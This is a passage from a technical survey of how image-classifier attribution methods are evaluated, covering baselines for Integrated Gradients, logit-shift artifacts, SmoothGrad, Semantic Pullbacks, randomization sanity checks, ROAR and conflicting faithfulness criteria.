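Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they doubted that experiments could reliably evaluate explanations. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the explanation may be wrong, the model may be behaving strangely, or the altered image may be unlike anything in training, and they knew of no test that could distinguish these cases. Their axioms leave more than one method possible. Scores computed along any path from baseline to input satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores) and the requirement that unused features score zero. The straight path is the only single path that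 also treats interchangeable features alike, but some averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, do so too.

For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is smaller all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". The Rescale rule also assigns everything to the smaller input, which led Shrikumar and colleagues to add a second rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

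### The choice of baseline

The baseline affects the scores as much as the method does. In the one-input example, with the input still at 2, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule both give the following results.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the input |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

All five scores satisfy completeness. The score of 0 is as correct as the score of 1, because changing the input from 1 to 2 does not change the output.

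For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline. They recommend a baseline on which the network's score for the class is close to zero, so that users can treat the explanation's scores as shares of the output itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. Imperceptible changes to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but the pattern of those changes would then show up in the explanation. An image of random noise meets both conditions about as well as a black one, but they found that black gives cleaner pictures of edges.

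With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ in the formula is zero. If a network recognises a black cat on a white sofa by the cat's colour, the map will attribute the decision entirely to the sofa.

Changing the range of the pixel values can change which color a baseline represents without anyone noticing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers that make identical predictions, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for the same images with values from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were the same. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all zeros produced different maps, because zero means black in the first range and white in the second. When both classifiers used a black image as the baseline, the maps matched.

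Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use the black background. For DNA sequences they use the typical frequencies of the four letters, or average the scores over many shuffled versions of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey list further options, such as the average input, a blurred copy of the image or random samples from the training data.

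With a sensible baseline, the method can reveal faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. An error in the architecture had kept the network from properly combining information about neighbouring atoms. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Both findings concern the function the network computes, so neither required the scores to show where a signal was.

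### Adding the same function to every logit

Gradients of the logit have a further problem, which has nothing to do with saturation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the formula that turns logits into probabilities, known as softmax:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same on every possible image, and so do the predictions and the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

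Suppose a network gives a picture a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 0.88. Now suppose we add five times the brightness of the top left pixel to both logits. If that brightness is 0.8, the logits become 7 and 5, and the probability is still 0.88. But the top left pixel's entry in both gradients rises by 5, so a map of either logit may now show a bright spot in that corner even if the corner has no influence on the classification.

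*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such a change to VGG19, a widely used image classifier. Heat maps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class being explained, while those based on its probabilities stayed the same as before.

The trick also works on methods that do not use backpropagation. A black-box method that blackens the corner would measure an extra drop of 4 in the "cat" logit, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would add 4 to the corner pixel's score for that logit. Any method that explains a single logit has this problem, because the classification depends only on the differences between logits.

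Gradients of the probabilities are safe from this particular change. The gradient of $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i \Bigl( \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x} \Bigr),$$

and since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient of $g$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same is true of the gradient of the training loss and of the gradient of "cat" minus "dog". A user who wants to know what separates two classes can therefore explain the difference between their logits and avoid the problem entirely.

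Probabilities, however, saturate. With two classes, the gradient of the probability equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference, and this factor is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss is also close to zero for such confident predictions, so small accidents of training can dominate it. They also show that adding a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss can change its slope far more than its value. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 but its slope can change by 10. This argument is weaker than the one about the added function $g$, because the ripple slightly alters the function, and averaging over a path removes nearly all of the ripple's effect but not that of $g$.

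The argument shows that logit maps can mislead, but it leaves open whether they do in ordinary networks, where nobody deliberately adds a corner detector to all the logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that both gradient-based methods and methods like Integrated Gradients located the relevant image regions better when explaining logits than when explaining probabilities. Still, because training leaves $g$ undetermined, it is odd that logit gradients show recognisable objects at all.

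Srinivas and Fleuret read $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant, as an estimate of how common the image $x$ is among pictures of class $i$. On this reading, the gradient of the logit points toward images that are more typical of the class. They hypothesize that if the estimate happens to resemble the real distribution of images, the gradient will resemble real objects, even though the classification does not depend on that resemblance.

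To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that improved the implicit estimate, another had a term that made it worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then set the pixels that had the smallest gradients to the image's average value and measured how well the network still classified the images. Gradients from the first and third versions were better at picking out dispensable pixels, and gradients from the second were the worst. The first version was 72.2% accurate and the third 76.6%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

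In Srinivas and Fleuret's most telling result, the gradients of the two improved versions identified the ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Much of that success probably comes from what the gradients contain about the images. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients reflect the implicit estimate rather than the classifier, and advise against using them. Their experiments make it plausible that the distribution of the data shapes the maps, but don't explain why ordinary training should produce a good estimate.

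### Whether large gradients mark informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the usual interpretation of a gradient map, that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. In their test, DiffROAR, they train a network and rank the pixels of every image by gradient size. They then make two new datasets, one that keeps only the top-ranked pixels of each image (say, the top 10%) and one that keeps only the bottom-ranked pixels, with all other pixels set to zero. They train a new network on each dataset. The DiffROAR score is the accuracy of the network trained on top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy of the one trained on bottom-ranked pixels. It should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels, and random rankings give zero on average.

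The results depended on the dataset. For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the score was positive throughout. For one trained on small pictures of clothing, the gradients mostly did no better than random rankings. For the deeper ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest.

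Shah and colleagues repeated the test with adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in the way that most damages the network's prediction, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The gradients of these networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores grew with the size of the alterations. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern as gradients of the logit, so the function $g$ from the previous argument cannot explain why the ordinary networks failed.

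DiffROAR measures whether the remaining pixels carry information about the class, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. A new network may learn from pixels that the original didn't use, or even from the shape of the blacked-out area. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't be conclusive without knowing which features a network has learned, and they built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which this is known.

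Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images, and blanking out the pattern block left almost all of their predictions unchanged, so they relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

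Shah and colleagues propose that the cause is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the signal appears in *other* images. A control experiment supports this. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark. The lines themselves therefore did not cause the highlighting in the first experiment.

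In their simplified mathematical version, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign gives the class. All the others are 0. A linear model that adds up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of those five and 0 for the rest. The gradient separates the positions that can hold the signal from those that can't, but it doesn't show which position holds it in a given input.

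A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient cannot show where the signal is in a particular one. The gradient of a network with a hidden layer can, but Shah and colleagues prove that it need not. They show that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every place that can hold the signal. Earlier theory indicates that training such a network, if it converges, ends at a classifier with the largest margin. The proof establishes only that a classifier with this uniform gradient exists, but networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way in their experiments. The gradients of adversarially trained networks did mark the place that held the signal.

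Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the ten-number problem, since every number except the signal is zero. It would not be enough for BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains bright lines.

The leaky gradient correctly describes the function, since the logit might well change if the stroke of a digit began to appear in the pattern block. But people generally read the map as showing where the evidence is in this image, and that reading is wrong. Adversarial training makes the reading correct, but it does so by producing a different network, whose clean maps do not explain the ordinary network that someone may already be using.

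### Noisy maps and averages over nearby images

The gradient of an ordinary image classifier, displayed as an image, looks like a scatter of bright and dark dots, with the object only vaguely visible. The computer calculates the gradient exactly, so the scatter is not measurement error, although people call it noise. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) attributes it to sharp fluctuations of the gradient between images that look identical.

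Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, describe how ReLUs can produce such fluctuations. A version of their example with three inputs is

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3).$$

At (2, 2, 0.1) both units are active, the third input cancels out, and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). At (2, 2, −0.1) the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1, 1). The output falls only from 4 to 3.9, but the third entry of the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. In a large network, many units are close to their thresholds on any given image, and each can switch parts of the map on or off.

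*SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the scatter by averaging. It adds random noise to the image, calculates the gradient, and repeats this with fresh noise:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In the example, with a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$, the third entry averages about 0.42 at the first point and 0.58 at the second, so the jump has become a gradual change. The same procedure can be applied to other methods, and *SmoothGrad* reports that it makes the pictures from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent.

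*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that the noise in the gradients cancels out while the main signal remains. That presupposes that the fluctuations are irrelevant to the question. A more neutral description is that, with enough samples, the average equals the gradient of a different function, namely the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad explains this blurred network exactly and the original one only roughly. The textbook accepts that its results are slightly less local than those of the plain gradient. (If a program averages the sizes of the gradients instead of their signed values, even this description fails.)

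Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input also does little against saturation. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope at a noisy copy is 1 only if the noise pushes it below 1, and 0 otherwise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2% of copies fall below 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.02. Integrated Gradients gives 1 because its path from the baseline to the input crosses the region where the slope is 1.

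Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that an average over nearby inputs does more than tidy up the picture. On their view, a neuron represents a feature only "in expectation". Any one image activates just some of the units that support the feature, so a single gradient contains fragments of it, and the whole feature appears only in the average over similar images. Their method, Semantic Pullbacks, estimates this average without sampling. (A pullback is what results when the network's active connections carry a neuron's weights back to the input, with the gates held fixed. In a ReLU network it is the same as the gradient.)

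The method changes only the backward pass. Where the gradient multiplies a returning number by 1 if the neuron was active and by 0 if not, Semantic Pullbacks multiply it by

$$\Phi(z/\tau),$$

where $z$ is the neuron's value before the ReLU, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. If the value varies among nearby images like a normal distribution with mean $z$ and standard deviation $\tau$, this factor is the fraction of those images on which the neuron is active. In the small "cat" network on the input (2, 1), the two hidden neurons have values of 1 and −1. With $\tau = 1$ the factors are 0.84 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0, and the result at the inputs is (2.2, −2.2) instead of (3, −3), because the inactive neuron now pulls slightly in the other direction.

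For a network with one hidden layer, these factors give the exact average gradient if the values are normally distributed. With more layers, the average involves products of gates from different layers, and multiplying their separate averages is correct only if the gates vary independently. Satkiewicz and colleagues state this assumption, but it is unlikely to hold because a neuron's value depends directly on which neurons below it are active. The result is therefore at best an approximation of the average their theory requires.

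They compared the method with established ones on 1,000 photographs and three pretrained networks. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. Infidelity is the squared error when the map is used to predict how the output changes after patches of the image are replaced. The two correlations measure in different ways whether pixels with higher scores affect the output more. Sensitivity is how much the map changes after a small change in the image. Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map of the regions relevant to the class.

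| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Pullbacks (single pass) | 65 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 598 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| Gradient times input | 423 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| DeepLIFT | 430 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 263,000 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

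The maps are clearly more stable than gradients, and they change when the user asks about a different class. The paper's summary overstates the evidence for their faithfulness. According to it, the maps have the highest monotonicity correlation, but Guided Grad-CAM's is higher. It also puts their infidelity several orders of magnitude below that of gradients, but the table shows a factor of about nine. Their faithfulness correlation of 0.10 is the best in the group but still very weak. Infidelity also depends on the scale of a map, so a map that marks the right pixels can still score badly if its values are too large or too small. An all-zero map would have been a useful reference point.

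Satkiewicz and colleagues did not include SmoothGrad, the obvious alternative, in these comparisons. The two methods can coincide for a single ReLU, as in the saturation example, where both give 0.16 when $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are 1. Without a direct comparison, the results don't show whether the theory of features "in expectation" explains the improvement or whether any reasonable smoothing would have done as well.

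The theory behind Semantic Pullbacks uses an average over similar images as they occur in the data, which would add the kind of information that was needed for linear models. But the method uses only the network, one image and a temperature that the user sets. The two-pixel model with the glare has no gates to soften, so the method returns the weights (1, −1). SmoothGrad also returns these weights, since every noisy copy of the image has the same gradient.

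## Testing whether an explanation depends on the network

Every backward rule uses the network's weights, but the resulting map may depend very little on what the network has learned. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed explaining the same image twice, once with the trained network and once with a network of the same design whose weights are random. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the explanation does not show what the trained network learned.

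One of their examples is an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. They explained a large network's estimate with guided backpropagation, replaced all its weights with random numbers, and explained the estimate again. The two pictures were almost indistinguishable.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and compared the new map with the original. They then did the same to each earlier layer in turn, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept all the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. Besides Inception v3, they tested small networks that classify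 handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare maps. Two are rank correlations, which order the pixels by score and compare the orderings, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps, and the last measure compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with images of random noise. All four measures were very close to zero, so a high value indicates a real likeness.

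The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed when the network's weights changed. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not change on any network or dataset tested.

That last result is stronger than guided backpropagation's formula allows. The formula's final step multiplies by the transposed weights of the first layer, so replacing those weights has to change the map at least a little. A complete lack of change suggests a fault in the code that produced the maps. Sixt and colleagues repeated the test with other software and reached a narrower, safer finding that the maps stay identical when the last layer is randomized. This happens because the rule discards negative numbers on the way back through the network. The same study found that most methods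 that propagate relevance fail the test too.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity to the original explanation was measured. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, which is enough to preserve the outline. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for digits, whose background is zero.

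Sundararajan and Taly replied to a companion paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by showing that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the signs of the attributions are kept. This is a fair defence of the attribution values, but it does not help someone who looks at a picture of their absolute values and recognises the bird.

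The second kind of test changes the data. Adebayo and colleagues trained a copy of each network on the same images with the labels randomly reassigned. The copy classified more than 95% of its training images correctly, which it could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left an explanation unchanged, it could not have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could have mistaken these last two kinds of map for explanations of a network that had learned to read digits.

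### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network or any training. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps and also responded least to randomization.

They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For a simpler version, suppose the image is a single row of pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and the filter is (1, −2). The five weighted sums are −5, −5, 3, −1 and −1, so only the unit that straddles the edge is active. The gradient is 1 at the third pixel, −2 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere. Changing the filter to (1, −3) makes the gradient at the fourth pixel −3, but the map still marks the edge. Many other filters, trained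 or random, would mark it too, because the units within a uniform region are all on or all off, and an edge breaks that pattern.

Edges also tend to outline objects, so a person who expects a map to show the bird will see the bird in it. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and conclude that visual inspection cannot tell a map that depends on the model from one that does not.

### What passing and failing prove

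A map that stays the same when the weights are replaced cannot help with tasks that depend on them, such as explaining why a network makes a certain mistake. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that it might still contain information about the architecture, since even untrained convolutional networks process images in useful ways.

The test can identify maps that have nothing to do with what the network learned, but a map that passes can still be wrong about it. The gradient of a linear model passes trivially because it is the model's list of weights, yet for the two pixels with the glare, it gives the uninformative pixel as large a score as the informative one. The gradients that highlighted the pattern block in Shah and colleagues' experiments also depend on the weights.

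Passing these tests still soon became a selling point. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the maps no longer show the digit's shape when the network has been trained on random labels. This removes a misleading picture, but it gives little evidence about whether the map marks the right pixels when the network has been trained on the correct labels.

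### Objections to the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomization test ranks explanation methods differently from another common test. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. If the map is good, the network's output should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

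Part of the reason lies in how SSIM treats noise. In each small window of two maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor nearly vanishes. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already produced these near-zero values. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be just scatter. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomizing the weights also makes the network's function less smooth, which adds noise of its own.

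Even an accurate map may change little under cascading randomization, because the test leaves the lower layers intact until late. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map must leave that pixel dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. On the input (2, 1), for example, only the first hidden neuron of the small "cat" network is active. Replacing its weight of 3 at the logit with −0.4 changes the gradient from (3, −3) to (−0.4, 0.4). Both gradients are correct, but their maps are identical once the signs are removed and the values are scaled to the same range.

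Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove a result implying that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it in only about 3% of random draws. They illustrate the effect by randomizing the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, an image classifier. Relevance maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

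Some networks' outputs barely change in the layer-by-layer test. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet, its 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed the randomized layer. The relevance map also stayed almost the same, as it should when the output changes so little.

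Binder and several of his co-authors helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their argument explains why a sound map may keep some of its structure after the weights change, but not why it would keep all of it. Guided backpropagation's success with blurred patches also doesn't show that its maps depend on the network, because blurring edges probably harms any classifier of photographs. It would be useful to know how well an edge detector does on the same test. Binder and colleagues accept the original claim that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they want researchers to use the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

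### Revised versions

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposes two fixes. The first averages over many noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The second, instead of comparing maps, measures how much the explanation's complexity rises when the whole network is randomized. A method that returns random dots gets no advantage from this, because its maps are equally complex before and after. But this version would not detect a map that moved from the right pixels to the wrong ones without becoming more complex.

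Other researchers have varied the procedure. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a map as changed if its SSIM falls below a threshold, and averages the results over all layers. Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing from the bottom up, which destroys the strong activations first. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the test in both directions and one layer at a time on a method that masks parts of the input. That method's maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized.

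A related check keeps the weights fixed and changes the class being explained. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies this check to satellite and aerial images, where a method does well if its maps for the two classes differ. The paper warns that the maps can be similar through no fault of the method, when one class present in the image dominates both explanations.

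### Routes that change under maps that do not

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests the calculation behind an explanation map rather than the map itself. The paper describes a backward pass as a game between two players who start at the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below. If the connection has a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. The players' best strategies define a probability for every route through the network. The weighted routes that reach each pixel are then added up, with a minus sign for those that end on the opponent's side. This sum is the gradient in one version of the game and a common form of relevance propagation in the other.

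Two networks can then be compared by their routes. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities that they assign to a route $\zeta$, the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

The distance between two networks' route probabilities is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no route. It can be 1 even when the networks' maps are identical. Suppose two networks each have two hidden neurons and two input pixels. One sends half its routes through the first neuron to the first pixel and half through the second neuron to the second pixel. The other sends half through the first neuron to the second pixel and half through the second neuron to the first pixel. They share no route, so the distance is 1, but each pixel receives half the routes in both networks.

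The results were similar under cascading randomization. The distance between the trained and the randomized network jumped at the first randomized layer and stayed near the distance between two entirely random networks, but the maps kept much of their structure. On a vision transformer, an image classifier that works on patches, the relevance map of the fully randomized network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original in absolute value. For another version of relevance propagation on VGG-16, the figure was 0.341. Across images, the change in routes was almost unrelated to the change in the map.

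The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the routes are added up at the pixels. The paper concedes that the maps still fail, and the calculation behind a map is of little use to someone who sees only the map. It is also hard to imagine a backward rule failing the new test, since random weights at a single layer already push the distance close to its maximum.

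### Deleting pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, a researcher leaves the network unchanged, removes pixels from the image from highest score to lowest, and records how fast the network's output falls. This measures something closer to what users want, but as Sundararajan and colleagues had worried, the output may change only because the damaged image is unlike the training data. Replacing the pixels with blurred ones, as Binder and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Binder and colleagues point out that randomization has the same weakness, because it examines implausible networks instead of implausible images.

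*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), the forerunner of the DiffROAR test, to solve this problem for images. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy means that the missing pixels carried information. ROAR repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of removal, so it requires a lot of computation. In a check on artificial data, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove.

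Familiar methods can do poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Guided backpropagation had done better than the gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' blurring test.

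As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR indicates which features of the dataset are informative more than which ones the original network used. DiffROAR has the same limitation. If two features carry the same information, a retrained network's accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network relied on only one. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry nearly the same information. A new network can therefore probably use them to make up for the isolated pixels removed by a map of scattered dots, whereas a blurry map removes whole patches.

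Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR favours blurry maps on three image datasets. They altered maps without using the network or the data, so the changes could not add information about the network's decisions, yet the scores often improved. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* contains a small example of this, in which smoothing one method's maps improved its score to match the best.

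### Criteria that disagree

Two deletion scores can conflict even within the same study. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many explanation methods on VGG-16 and included a map of random scores. Its selectivity and pixel-flipping scores both measure how the output changes as parts of the image are removed.

| Method | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (higher is better) |
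|---|---|---|
| Random map | 3.57 | 1.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.84 | 1.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.45 | 1.95 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.28 | 2.30 |
| Occlusion | 5.21 | 1.22 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do worse than a random map on the first score and better on the second. Occlusion, which directly measures the effect of covering part of the image, does worse than the random map on both. The table lists occlusion with absolute values, which may have worsened its results, because a region that counts against the class then ranks as high as one that counts for it. Guided backpropagation does well on both scores, though Zimmermann and Loho chose the layer at which they computed its map.

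Measurement noise cannot explain all such conflicts. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the error made when the scores are used to predict changes in the output. The other two criteria apply to an explanation that names a few important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only those features remain, which should be small, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, which should be large.

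Suppose a network assigns a cat probability of 0.9 to a picture with two ears and whiskers. The probability is the same with one ear as with two. Removing only the whiskers lowers it to 0.6, and removing only the ears lowers it to 0.2. One explanation highlights the left ear and another highlights the whiskers.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
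|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 0.3 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness correctly rank the ear and the whiskers differently. The ear scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the decision better on its own, and the whiskers score higher on comprehensiveness because removing them does more damage.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model or which changes to the input should count as evidence, so anyone who applies a criterion has to justify those choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, which states the principal reasons for the refusal. The law and the purpose of the notice settle some, but not all, of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons.

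## Backward rules that discard negative signals

Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained network as for a randomized one in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but it did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the pixels it highlighted. Both results are largely due to the method discarding negative signals during the backward pass. DeconvNet also discards them, and people liked both methods because their maps are much sharper than gradient maps.

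### Three rules at a ReLU

Let $z$ be a neuron's value before the ReLU on the forward pass, and let $r$ be the number that returns to it from the layer above. The number that continues downward is

$$\text{gradient: } r\,\mathbb{1}[z>0], \qquad \text{DeconvNet: } r\,\mathbb{1}[r>0], \qquad \text{guided: } r\,\mathbb{1}[z>0]\,\mathbb{1}[r>0],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four neurons cover all the cases.

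| Neuron | Value before the ReLU | Returning number | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B is active, and each unit increase in its output lowers the class logit by 5. Only the gradient keeps this negative signal. Neuron C is inactive, but DeconvNet still passes the signal of 6 down.

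Neither method's rule came from an analysis of how networks decide. Zeiler and Fergus removed negative numbers because the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, and they wanted a reconstruction of those outputs to have the same property. *Striving for Simplicity* describes a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet has no switches to use, and its pictures of the network's higher layers were not recognisable. The paper therefore adds the forward mask, $\mathbb{1}[z>0]$, as a substitute for the switches. It justifies dropping negative numbers on the ground that they belong to neurons that reduce the activation under study. This is reasonable for picturing what excites a unit, but a classifier's decision also depends on the evidence against each class.

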